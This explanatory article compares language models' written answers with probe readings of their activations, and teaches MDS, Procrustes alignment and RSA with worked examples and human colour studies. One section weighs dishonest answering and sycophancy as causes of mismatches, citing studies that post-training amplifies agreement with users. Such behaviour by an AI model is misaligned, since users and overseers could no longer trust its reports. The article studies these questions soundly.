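# When a language model's stated beliefs and its internal representations disagree about the world

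## Asking a model and reading its activations

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. People ask such models how things in the world relate, such as which of two towns is closer to a third, or whether turquoise is more like green or blue. Researchers can also study these relations through a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. From the activations for a town's name, they can estimate where the town is. Doing this for enough towns produces a map, which they can compare with the map implied by the model's answers. Sometimes the two do not match. Researchers disagree about what a mismatch means, partly because they have not agreed on what it would take for a model to believe something.

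### From text to probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a starting vector, a list of often several thousand numbers set during training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which process them in sequence to produce an output. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms the result at each position separately. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, the starting vector for "bat" has features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and attention may drop the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

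The list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, while it processes a piece of text, is an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for one token. Each layer adds to a running total. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the first 20 layers have contributed, a property that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call central to the study of model internals. It follows that "Paris" has no single activation. It has one at every layer, and each depends on the words that came before.

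After the last layer $L$ the model converts the activation into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the activation, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To produce a written answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

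### What later training changes

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage usually called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and suitable replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

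Raters in post-training judge only the model's text, and post-training leaves the way the model stores facts largely unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took activations from a true sentence, such as one placing a city in its country, and put them into a matching false sentence, one layer and one position at a time. They recorded where the swap pushed the model's verdict towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern of influential layers and positions in the base model correlated with the pattern in its post-trained version at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model nearly always still worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse swap often failed, so post-training had also added something new.

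But even if facts stay in the same place, the distances among them can change, and a model's map of the world consists of those distances. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how tightly texts with the same emotion cluster in a model's activations, using a score from −1 to 1 where higher means tighter. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in Gemma-9B the score fell from 0.089 in the base model to 0.038 after tuning. All four scores are low and the two families moved in opposite directions, so the results are weak evidence for any general rule, but they are enough reason to check each model before assuming that post-training leaves its geometry alone.

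Post-training can also change how a model's activations affect its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Simple predictors trained on the activations separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average. It helped when the models judged whether statements were true. Several base models had failed to use the information in their activations for this task, and post-training corrected their answers.

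### The three sources and the probe

Three sources provide evidence about how a model relates one item to another: the written answer, the probabilities behind that answer, and the activations. Users get the written answer, which contains the least information. For example, if the program always picks the most likely token, the model writes "B" whether it gives "B" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

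Activations do not come labelled, so researchers use a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen property from them. To build one for location, a researcher records the activation $h$ for each of several thousand city names, fits a rule $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ that predicts latitude and longitude from $h$, and tests it on cities left out of the fitting. The fitting changes nothing in the model, which is why *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) calls the probe a measuring instrument. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that the model may never use the information a probe finds, and that a flexible probe can memorise its training examples, so that its score reflects the probe more than the model. One check is to scramble the labels and see how well the probe still does.

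It also matters when the activations are recorded. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a post-trained model's activations mostly lay along the base model's directions while it processed text from other sources, but rotated into other directions, largely keeping their shape, while it generated its own text. Because rotation preserves distances, a map of the distances between activations could remain accurate in both cases even if a probe fitted on one failed on the other.

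Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared the written answers, output probabilities and activations of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it a set of premises and a candidate conclusion 1,200 times, with half the conclusions valid, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model wrote YES every time, so its answers were 50% correct and didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. In its output probabilities, though, the margin of YES over NO was larger for the valid conclusion in about 89% of randomly chosen pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. A probe on the activations ranked such pairs correctly about 96% of the time if it read a late enough layer. Up to layer 4 it did little better than chance, and by layer 16 its performance had levelled off. Some of that performance didn't depend on logic, since a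 probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly with the premises removed, presumably because many of the altered conclusions looked odd by themselves.

Outside researchers often lack access to one or more of the three sources. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) noted that ChatGPT provided probabilities for at most five candidate tokens and Gemini provided none. Reading activations requires the model's weights, which many leading companies do not release. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside researchers can study those models only through their behaviour, as psychologists studied people before brain imaging.

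### Three cities and three readings

Suppose a model writes that city A is 500 km from city B and 600 km from city C. When asked which is nearer to A, it answers "B", with a probability of 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C. A researcher then applies a probe to the model's activations for the three city names. The probe places B 500 km due north of A and C 200 km due east of A, which would make C nearer and contradicts the model's answers. Nothing so far indicates which distances are correct, and both sets may be wrong.

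The model may be answering dishonestly. It would then hold that C is nearer, in a form that could have guided its answer, but say "B" because something in its training or in the conversation favours that reply. This would be the worst explanation for the company, because asking again more carefully might not help, and the company would have reason to distrust the model's answers on every other topic where the same incentive operates, including topics nobody has probed. The activations would be a better guide than the answers to what the model holds.

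Post-training does create incentives of this sort. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, and found that post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged but amplified the components that carry a user's stated opinion. If the company had written "B is the closer one, I think", that effect might explain the whole gap. Whether such a reply is dishonest or just the product of a leading question depends on how much intent dishonesty requires.

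The gap may instead come from a failure of elicitation or of measurement. Elicitation means finding out what a model believes by asking it, and it includes the choice of question and answer format. Qwen3-0.6B's unbroken run of YES answers is a clear case of failed elicitation. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin between YES and NO ranked the conclusions well but always fell on the YES side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much. Neither change required examining the model's internals. Elicitation failed differently with their 8-billion-parameter model, which gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies.

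The probe can also be wrong. Suppose it shrinks all east–west distances to a third of their proper size. Then the activations really place C 600 km from A, just as the model wrote, and the probe causes the gap. The company should therefore not assume that the internal map is the accurate one. If elicitation or measurement is at fault, the remedy is easy and there is little reason for wider suspicion. The company can reword the question, try several formats and look at the probabilities where the service shows them.

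The remaining possibility is that the model has no single belief about how far apart the cities are. Its answers to distance questions might draw on phrases from its training data ("a short drive from A"), while the coordinates found by a probe serve another purpose, such as predicting which country or climate a text will mention next. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reaches a related conclusion about true and false statements, attributing most disagreements between outputs and probes to their different routes to a prediction. If this is right, there is no hidden belief about distance for the company to recover. It has to test the model against real distances on the specific task it needs, because a good score on one kind of question is weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

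These readings can overlap, and real cases are hard to sort. For example, when Ku and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it warned against stereotyping. When they gave it a list of words to pair with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben. They present this as alignment training concealing what the model represents, but it fits the third reading at least as well, since a model could associate words this way without holding an opinion about women.

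### Why a pattern of distances helps

With three cities, a reversal of B and C could be deception, a bad question, a squeezed axis or noise, and nobody could tell which. Adding cities quickly changes this, because $n$ cities have $n(n-1)/2$ distances among them, or 435 for thirty cities. A flat map of thirty cities takes only 57 numbers to specify, two coordinates per city minus three, because shifting or rotating the whole map changes no distance. The 435 distances therefore constrain one another heavily. Random errors will break these constraints, producing a table of distances that no flat map fits, and a different table each time someone asks the model.

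Errors with a common cause form patterns. If a model misplaces one city, all 29 of that city's distances to the others will be wrong, and moving the city would correct them all. If a probe compresses the east–west axis, it shortens the distances between cities that lie east and west of each other but not between those that lie north and south. Researchers routinely make these comparisons with methods such as multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, and representational similarity analysis, which correlates two such tables. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the answers and activations of eight models in this way, using words instead of cities.

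The pattern of errors also suggests their source. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. If a similar bias affected distance answers, too many of them would be round figures, and changing the answer format, say from kilometres to a choice between two cities, should remove the bias. Dishonest errors should instead follow an incentive. For example, the model might understate the distances to whichever city the user had praised and leave the rest unchanged. If the model has no single belief, there should be two maps that each stay stable when the prompts are reworded but differ from each other, and each should predict some of the model's behaviour better than the other does.

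## How distance judgments are turned into a map

Each of the three readings makes a prediction about a whole pattern of distances, but a model gives its judgments one at a time, such as how many kilometres separate two cities or which of two colours is closer to a third. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) combines these judgments into a map by placing the items so that the distances between them match the judgments as closely as possible.

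Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, point to a 1635 map of County Durham by the cartographer Jacob van Langren, printed with a table of the distances between the county's towns. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) builds such a map from the table alone. Psychologists developed it in the twentieth century to study how people judge the similarity of colours, sounds and other stimuli, and Ku and colleagues include it among the methods that carry over to language models.

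The input is a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (Adams, Blumstein and Kassab, 2019) defines it as having zeros on its diagonal, no negative entries, and the same entry for a and b as for b and a. Judgments do not always meet these conditions, which later led to a well-known objection to the whole approach.

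### Classical MDS in four steps

Four hypothetical towns, SW, SE, NE and NW, lie at the corners of a rectangle that measures 4 km from west to east and 3 km from south to north. The diagonals are 5 km. The rectangle can be recovered from just the six distances between the towns using classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), which Warren Torgerson had worked out by 1952, as Meulman recounts in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*.

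The first step is to square every distance. With the towns in the order SW, SE, NE, NW, this gives

$$D_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&16&25&9\\16&0&9&25\\25&9&0&16\\9&25&16&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second step is double-centring. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add back the mean of the whole table, and multiply the result by −1/2. In matrix form,

$$B=-\tfrac12\,J D_2 J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

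where $n$ is the number of items, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Every mean in this example is 12.5, so an entry of 16 becomes −½(16 − 12.5) = −1.75, and the whole table becomes

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}6.25&-1.75&-6.25&1.75\\-1.75&6.25&1.75&-6.25\\-6.25&1.75&6.25&-1.75\\1.75&-6.25&-1.75&6.25\end{pmatrix}$$

This odd-looking operation has a simple purpose. If $x_i$ holds the coordinates of town $i$, measured from the centre of the map, then

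$$d_{ij}^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

Centring removes the first two terms, which each depend on only one town. Multiplying by −1/2 then leaves $x_i\cdot x_j$, the inner product of the two positions. So $B=XX^{\top}$, where $X$ is the table of coordinates the researcher wants.

The third step finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $B$. Each eigenvector is a list of four numbers, one per town, that keeps its proportions when $B$ multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which $B$ scales it. The eigenvalues are 16, 9, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 16 is (−½, ½, ½, −½), which separates the western towns from the eastern ones, and the eigenvector for 9 is (−½, −½, ½, ½), which separates south from north.

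The last step is to multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives west–east coordinates of −2, 2, 2 and −2, and south–north coordinates of −1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The four points are the corners of a rectangle 4 km by 3 km.

One eigenvalue is always zero because of the centring. The other zero means that two dimensions are enough for the towns. Adams and colleagues state the general rule that points in some ordinary space can reproduce the distances exactly if and only if $B$ has no negative eigenvalue, and that the number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions required. To make a flat map when more than two eigenvalues are positive, classical MDS keeps the two largest. Among flat maps, the result minimises strain, which is the sum of squared differences between the entries of $B$ and the inner products in the map.

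### Judgments that fit no map

Suppose someone gets the sides right but judges both diagonals to be 6 km. Every triangle inequality still holds, since 6 is less than 3 + 4, so no detour through another town is shorter than the direct route. But the eigenvalues are now 21.5, 14.5, 0 and −5.5. Because one of them is negative, no flat map fits these judgments in any number of dimensions.

Elementary geometry leads to the same conclusion. In any quadrilateral, even one bent out of the plane, the squares of the two diagonals add up to no more than the squares of the four sides. Here the squares of the sides add up to 16 + 9 + 16 + 9 = 50. The squares of two 5 km diagonals also add up to 50, but those of two 6 km diagonals add up to 72, which is too large. If the judge had instead underestimated both diagonals at 4.5 km, the eigenvalues would have been about 13.6, 6.6, 2.4 and 0, and a three-dimensional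 map would have fitted the distances perfectly.

The impossible judgments could be correct as driving distances if the roads along the sides were straight and the roads across the middle were winding. Adams and colleagues use the road distances between ten US cities as their example of a table that no set of points reproduces exactly. Distances along a curve can have the same problem. So a negative eigenvalue in a table of a model's answers might mean only that the model's training data contained travel distances, while the researcher assumed straight-line distances.

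Classical MDS still produces a map in such cases because it drops the negative eigenvalue. For the four towns, it draws a rectangle of about 4.64 by 3.81 km, with diagonals of 6 km. The squared length of the long side was 16, which is 21.5 − 5.5, and dropping the −5.5 leaves 21.5. The sides therefore come out too long, although Groenen and Borg list distances that are too short among the method's common faults.

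They also note that real data almost never fit exactly, so a small negative eigenvalue is unsurprising. Its size matters, and so does whether it persists when someone collects the judgments again. Here, a 20% error in two of the six distances produced a negative eigenvalue a quarter the size of the largest positive one.

### Using only the order

Classical MDS treats the numbers it is given as actual distances. That is reasonable for kilometres but much less so for ratings, where the ranking of the pairs is more reliable than the numbers themselves. For example, a person who rates the difference between one pair of colours 8 out of 10 and another pair 4 may not see the first difference as twice as large.

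In 1962, the psychologist Roger Shepard described in *The Analysis of Proximities* a computer program that could build a map from judgments that rose or fell steadily with distance, even if the exact relationship was unknown. The program moved the points until the order of their distances matched the order of the judgments. Shepard, quoted by Meulman, said the process first reached a stable arrangement on 17 March 1961 and regularly gave "results of surprising precision" from then on. Researchers call this method nonmetric or ordinal MDS.

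Shepard's procedure did not centre on an explicit measure of how badly a map fitted. His colleague Joseph Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, supplied one and made it the quantity to minimise. He named it stress. Groenen and Borg write it as

$$\text{Stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\hat d_{ij}-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two points on the current map and $\hat d_{ij}$ is a target for it. (Software often reports the square root.) The targets must follow the order of the judgments, and among all the targets that do so, a step called monotone regression finds those closest to the current distances. Suppose three pairs, listed from most to least similar, lie 2, 5 and 4 apart on the map. The last two are in the wrong order, so the regression gives both a target of 4.5, their average.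 Stress is then (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / (4 + 25 + 16), or about 0.011. The program shifts the points to lower it, computes new targets, and repeats until nothing improves.

The choice of method affects the map of the towns. If the map is fitted to the judged kilometres themselves, minimising stress spreads the error over all six distances. If it is fitted only to the order of the judgments, the original rectangle has zero stress, because its distances of 3, 4 and 5 are in the same order as the judgments of 3, 4 and 6.

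| | Long side | Short side | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged distances | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Classical MDS | 4.64 | 3.81 | 6.00 |
| Stress, judged distances as targets | 4.44 | 3.33 | 5.55 |
| Stress, order only | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The perfect fit in the last row is weak evidence that the map has the right proportions. A 10 by 1 rectangle would also have had zero stress, because its diagonals are also longer than its long sides, which are longer than its short sides. Four items have only six distances, so the order of those distances constrains the map very little. With thirty items, there are 435 distances and 94,395 pairs of distances to compare, which usually leaves the points little room to move.

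Groenen and Borg illustrate the method with a 1957 experiment in which Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people who did not know the code, and asked whether the two signals in each pair were the same. The similarity of two signals was the proportion of people who confused them. Ordinal MDS arranged the 36 signals along two directions, one for length and one for the mix of short and long beeps. The program had no information about either property, so finding them is good evidence that both affected what the listeners heard.

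A tidy map is not always evidence of structure, though. Groenen and Borg report a result by Andreas Buja and colleagues that if every pair has the same dissimilarity, minimising stress in two dimensions arranges the items in concentric circles. A model that gave every pair of colours the same rating could therefore appear to have a colour wheel, so researchers should check that the ratings vary before drawing a map. The program can also stop at an arrangement that no small shift improves, even though a better one exists. This happens often in two dimensions, so researchers usually run the program from many starting arrangements and keep the best result. Classical MDS avoids this problem because it computes its answer directly from the eigenvalues.

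### Lining up two maps

MDS cannot recover a map's position, orientation or handedness from distances, because sliding, turning or mirroring the map leaves every distance unchanged. If it is given only the order of the distances, it cannot recover scale either, since doubling every distance keeps the order the same. A model that had east and west reversed throughout would still judge distances correctly, and only a question about direction would reveal the mistake. A probe trained on latitude and longitude does not have this limitation, because its training data include directions.

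To compare an MDS map with an atlas, or with a map from a probe, a researcher first has to undo these arbitrary differences. Procrustes alignment does so by finding the rotation or reflection $R$, the scale $s$ and the shift $t$ that bring the points $y_i$ of one map as close as possible to the points $x_i$ of the other:

$$\min_{s,R,t}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big\|x_i-(s\,R\,y_i+t)\big\|^2$$

(The Procrustes of Greek myth stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed.) The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Centre both maps on zero, which settles the shift, and write them as tables $X$ and $Y$ with a row for each item. Then take the singular value decomposition $Y^{\top}X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The best rotation or reflection of the rows of $Y$ is $UV^{\top}$, and the best scale is the sum of the entries on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ divided by $\|Y\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $Y$. The mismatch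 that remains, as a share of the total spread of $X$, is

$$1-\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\|X\|^2\,\|Y\|^2}$$

The mismatch is 0 for a perfect match. Alignment also leaves an error for each item, and these errors are often more informative than the total. For example, the faulty probe from the three-city example shrank every east–west distance to a third. Applying it to the four towns gives a mismatch of 0.24 after alignment. Each town lies about 1.1 km too close to the middle east–west and 0.5 km too far from it north–south. This regular pattern suggests that the problem is in how the probe treats one axis.

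### Comparing distances without a map

Procrustes alignment needs coordinates for both maps, so MDS must first convert the model's distance judgments into coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two tables of distances directly, without building a map.

The idea behind it comes from Shepard and Susan Chipman, who asked in 1970 how something in the head could resemble something in the world. Nothing in a brain has to be triangular for a person to think of a triangle. They proposed that if two shapes are alike, their internal representations should be alike too, whatever form those representations take. They called this match between relations, rather than between the things themselves, a second-order isomorphism. Neuroscientists later built RSA on this idea to compare brain regions, species and computer models. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler,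 Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists second-order isomorphism with MDS among the methods cognitive scientists use to study whether people share the same representations.

For activations, the analysis starts by measuring how far apart they are. *Representational models* gives two common choices. If $u_i$ is the activation for item $i$ and $P$ is the number of values in it, they are

$$d_{ij}^2=\frac{\|u_i-u_j\|^2}{P}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

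Squared Euclidean distance depends on the length and direction of the activations, while cosine distance depends only on direction. The activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine distance of 0 but a squared Euclidean distance of 4, so two researchers who use different measures can get different internal geometries from the same activations.

The researcher then writes out the $n(n-1)/2$ distances from the activations as one list, writes out the judged distances as another in the same order, and correlates them. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, neuroimaging studies commonly use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the ranks of pair $k$ in the two lists, then

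$$\rho=\frac{\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)(q_k-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2\,\sum_k(q_k-\bar q)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists rank the pairs identically.

Neither list contains coordinates, so the method is practical for systems as different as a set of ratings and a layer with thousands of numbers. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that renumbering the neurons or rotating the whole set of response patterns doesn't change the table of distances. Researchers therefore don't have to match the neurons in one brain to those in another, which *Representational geometry* notes can be difficult and generally takes a separate experiment.

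However, RSA does not detect some large errors. The table compares three distortions of the four towns with the true rectangle. For the distortion with long diagonals, the Procrustes value is calculated from the classical MDS map.

| Distortion | Procrustes mismatch | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| East and west swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Both diagonals judged to be 6 km | 0.002 | 1 |
| East–west distances shrunk to a third | 0.24 | 0.5 |

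Both methods detect the squeezed axis but miss the mirror image. They barely detect judgments that no map can fit, because those judgments preserve the order of the distances. Checking whether a set of answers could describe a real place also requires looking at the eigenvalues.

Distances that share an item are not independent observations, so significance tests on them need care. Researchers usually shuffle the item names in one table many times and count how often the shuffled table correlates with the other table at least as strongly as the original does. Shuffling also gives a baseline for Procrustes alignment, which finds a best fit even between unrelated maps.

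### Tversky's objection

MDS assumes that dissimilarity behaves like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, disputed this. A distance $\delta$ has to satisfy three axioms:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{Minimality:}&&\delta(a,b)\ge\delta(a,a)=0\\&\text{Symmetry:}&&\delta(a,b)=\delta(b,a)\\&\text{Triangle inequality:}&&\delta(a,b)+\delta(b,c)\ge\delta(a,c)\end{aligned}$$

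Minimality implies that every item is equally similar to itself. In the Morse experiment, 94% of listeners recognised two playings of the signal for zero as the same, but only 84% did so for the letter B. Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics (he was writing in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

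He mainly challenged the assumption that similarity is symmetric. He asked 69 students in Israel which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. For all 21 pairs he tested, most students preferred the phrase that put the less prominent country first. This could have been a matter of style, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with each pair in opposite orders for the two groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. In another experiment, people compared block letters flashed on a screen with a standard letter. They wrongly judged the two identical 17.1% of the time when the letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the letter.

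Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for the features of $a$ and $b$, his contrast model is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and the terms cover the features $a$ and $b$ share, those only $a$ has, and those only $b$ has. People attend more to the subject of a comparison, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose China and North Korea share 4 features, China has 6 of its own, and North Korea has 2. With $\theta$ = 1, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.25, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5.

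The case against the triangle inequality is weak, as Tversky largely conceded. Ratings have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to all of them can remove any violation. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. Nonmetric MDS relies on this freedom to shift the ratings.

The asymmetries are real, but they may not reflect similarity itself. Tversky expected them to disappear if the question had no direction, as in "how similar are a and b to each other?", and he accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from biases attached to single items, such as how readily an item comes to mind, with an ordinary symmetric similarity underneath. The algebra favours his caution. If the prominence of separate features simply adds up, the contrast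 model implies

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B)-f(A)]$$

which is a difference between two numbers, one for each item. A symmetric distance plus a bias for each item gives the same pattern, so asymmetry of this kind cannot by itself show that the geometric picture is wrong.

In a study of language models, the objection is stronger for some topics than for others. The similarity of two countries or ideas may depend on which is compared to which, but the straight-line distance between two towns is the same in both directions. If a model puts Leeds 300 km from London but London 270 km from Leeds, at least one answer is wrong, and the discrepancy is a clue to how the model produced them.

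### What averaging hides

The usual treatment discards that clue. Groenen and Borg explain that a distance model counts asymmetries as errors, so the analyst makes the table symmetric before scaling it, commonly by averaging the two orders of each pair. Averaging keeps only one half of the data. Any square table $S$ splits into two parts:

$$S=\tfrac12\,(S+S^{\top})+\tfrac12\,(S-S^{\top})$$

The left-hand part holds the averages and goes into MDS. The right-hand, skew-symmetric part holds half the difference between the two orders. Some methods draw this part as small arrows on the map, though in 2013 Groenen and Borg knew of no user-friendly software for these methods.

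Averaging the two orders of a comparison can hide a large difference between them. In the Morse data, 31% of listeners called B and D the same when B came first, and 62% did when D came first. The average is 46.5%, and from that alone an analyst cannot tell this pair from one that scored 46% and 47%. The signal for D is the same as B's without the last short beep, and Tversky found in the same experiment that listeners more often said "same" when the shorter signal came first.

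If a model tends to favour whichever option comes first, asking in both orders and averaging the answers will cancel much of that tendency. But averaging also removes the skew-symmetric part of the table of answers, which measures how much they differ between the two orders. If that part is large, it is a sign that elicitation failed or that the model has no single belief about the distance. Distances between fixed activations are symmetric by construction, so after averaging, answers that contradict each other whenever the order changes may look just as coherent as the activations.

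The skew-symmetric part can also help identify the cause of the asymmetry. If each item has its own prominence or bias, the differences should add up, so that the difference for a and c equals the difference for a and b plus the difference for b and c. The Morse signals B, C and D fail this test badly. Reversing the order changed the result by 1 percentage point for B and C and by nothing for C and D, but by 31 points for B and D. Assigning a single number to each signal can't produce that pattern, so something about B and D as a pair must have affected the listeners' answers.

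## Human studies in which words and perceptions give different maps

A person can judge how similar red and green are from the words alone or while looking at two patches of colour. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns each set of judgments into a map, so one person can have two maps of the same colours. The two maps look alike for people with normal colour vision but differ in a regular way for people with red-green colour blindness, although nobody thinks these people are lying about red and green.

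### Judging names and judging colours

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had people rank the 36 possible pairs of nine hues from most to least similar. The hues were red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. People ranked the pairs from the names alone, and sighted people also ranked them while looking at the colours. Marmor's *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (1978) cites an earlier, unpublished report of the experiment and gives the group sizes as 14 people with normal vision, 11 colour-blind people and 6 people blind from birth.

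| Group | Map from names | Map from colours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vision | Colour circle | The same circle |
| Colour-blind | Colour circle | Circle collapsed along red–green |
| Blind from birth | Two loose clusters, warm and cool | None |

Colour-blind people produced Newton's colour circle from colour names, with the hues in the order of the spectrum and violet joined to red. When they looked at the colours themselves, the red and green sides of the circle moved closer together.

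The collapse results from how their eyes work. According to Lillo, Davies and colleagues, over 6% of European men inherit some form of red-green colour blindness. About a quarter of these men have only two kinds of cone pigment in the central retina, where most people have three, and the rest have one abnormal pigment. The map from names must come from something else, presumably years of hearing other people talk about colours. So a colour-blind man can sincerely rank "red" and "green" as very different, which is true of how most people see them, and then accurately report that he finds the two patches hard to tell apart.

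### Colour words without colour vision

Shepard and Cooper's blind participants did worse with colour names than the colour-blind participants did. All the blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. According to Marmor, Shepard and Cooper suggested that people need first-hand experience of at least some colours before they can learn about the rest from language. But one of their participants, a rod monochromat who saw only light and dark, performed roughly like the people with normal colour vision, despite having no more experience of hue than the blind participants. This result counts against their suggestion, though it comes from only one person.

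Marmor repeated the colour-name test with 48 college students. Sixteen were totally blind by the age of six months, 16 had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 could see. She told them to call two colours similar if they blended into each other, giving the example of white blending through grey into black. All three groups produced the colour circle. The early-blind group departed from it only by swapping two pairs of neighbouring colours, gold with yellow and purple with violet.

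A group map can look orderly even if few of its members have orderly knowledge, so Marmor also checked individuals. She used a version of MDS called INDSCAL, which fits one map to the whole group and then gives each person a weight for each dimension. In two dimensions, the distance between items $i$ and $j$ for person $k$ is

$$d_{ij}^{(k)}=\sqrt{w_{k1}(x_{i1}-x_{j1})^2+w_{k2}(x_{i2}-x_{j2})^2}$$

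where the $x$ values are positions on the shared map and the $w$ values are that person's weights. Put red and green at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, and yellow and blue at 1 and −1 on the vertical one. With both weights at 1, red is 2 from green and about 1.41 from yellow. If someone's horizontal weight is only 0.04, red is 0.4 from green but still 1.02 from yellow, and yellow is still 2 from blue. A single low weight can therefore describe the collapse that colour-blind people show.

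The method also measures how much of the variation in each person's judgments the shared map explains, and here Marmor's groups differed.

| Group | Variation the group map explains | People for whom it explains over half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
| Late blind | 72% | 15 of 16 |
| Early blind | 44% | 7 of 16 |

Among the early blind, the figure ranged from 8% to 83%, and the highest was above that of the least typical sighted student (66%). Some people with no experience of colour evidently know the relations among colour words very well, while others hardly know them.

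The early-blind students did not need to recall a spectrum or colour wheel to do well. Ten said they had neither used nor thought of one, and as a group they produced as good a circle as the five who had. They mostly attributed their knowledge of colour to chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and to advice on how to dress.

Marmor thought that Shepard and Cooper might have tested too few blind people, or people of a different age. Her choice of students may also matter. Within her early-blind group, the fit to the circle correlated at 0.65 with scores on a verbal intelligence test, and the group's average score was 114, compared with 100 in the general population. A group with lower verbal scores might well have produced something closer to two clusters. Both experiments indicate that language can teach the colour circle, but their results differ on how often it does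 so in people who have never seen.

People can also know something without using it to make comparisons. The American Scholar describes a 2007 study in which blind people knew the colours of fruits and vegetables perfectly well but relied on colour less than sighted people did when comparing three of them. A similarity map based on those comparisons would have understated what the blind participants knew. Similarly, a dimension missing from a language model's answers doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

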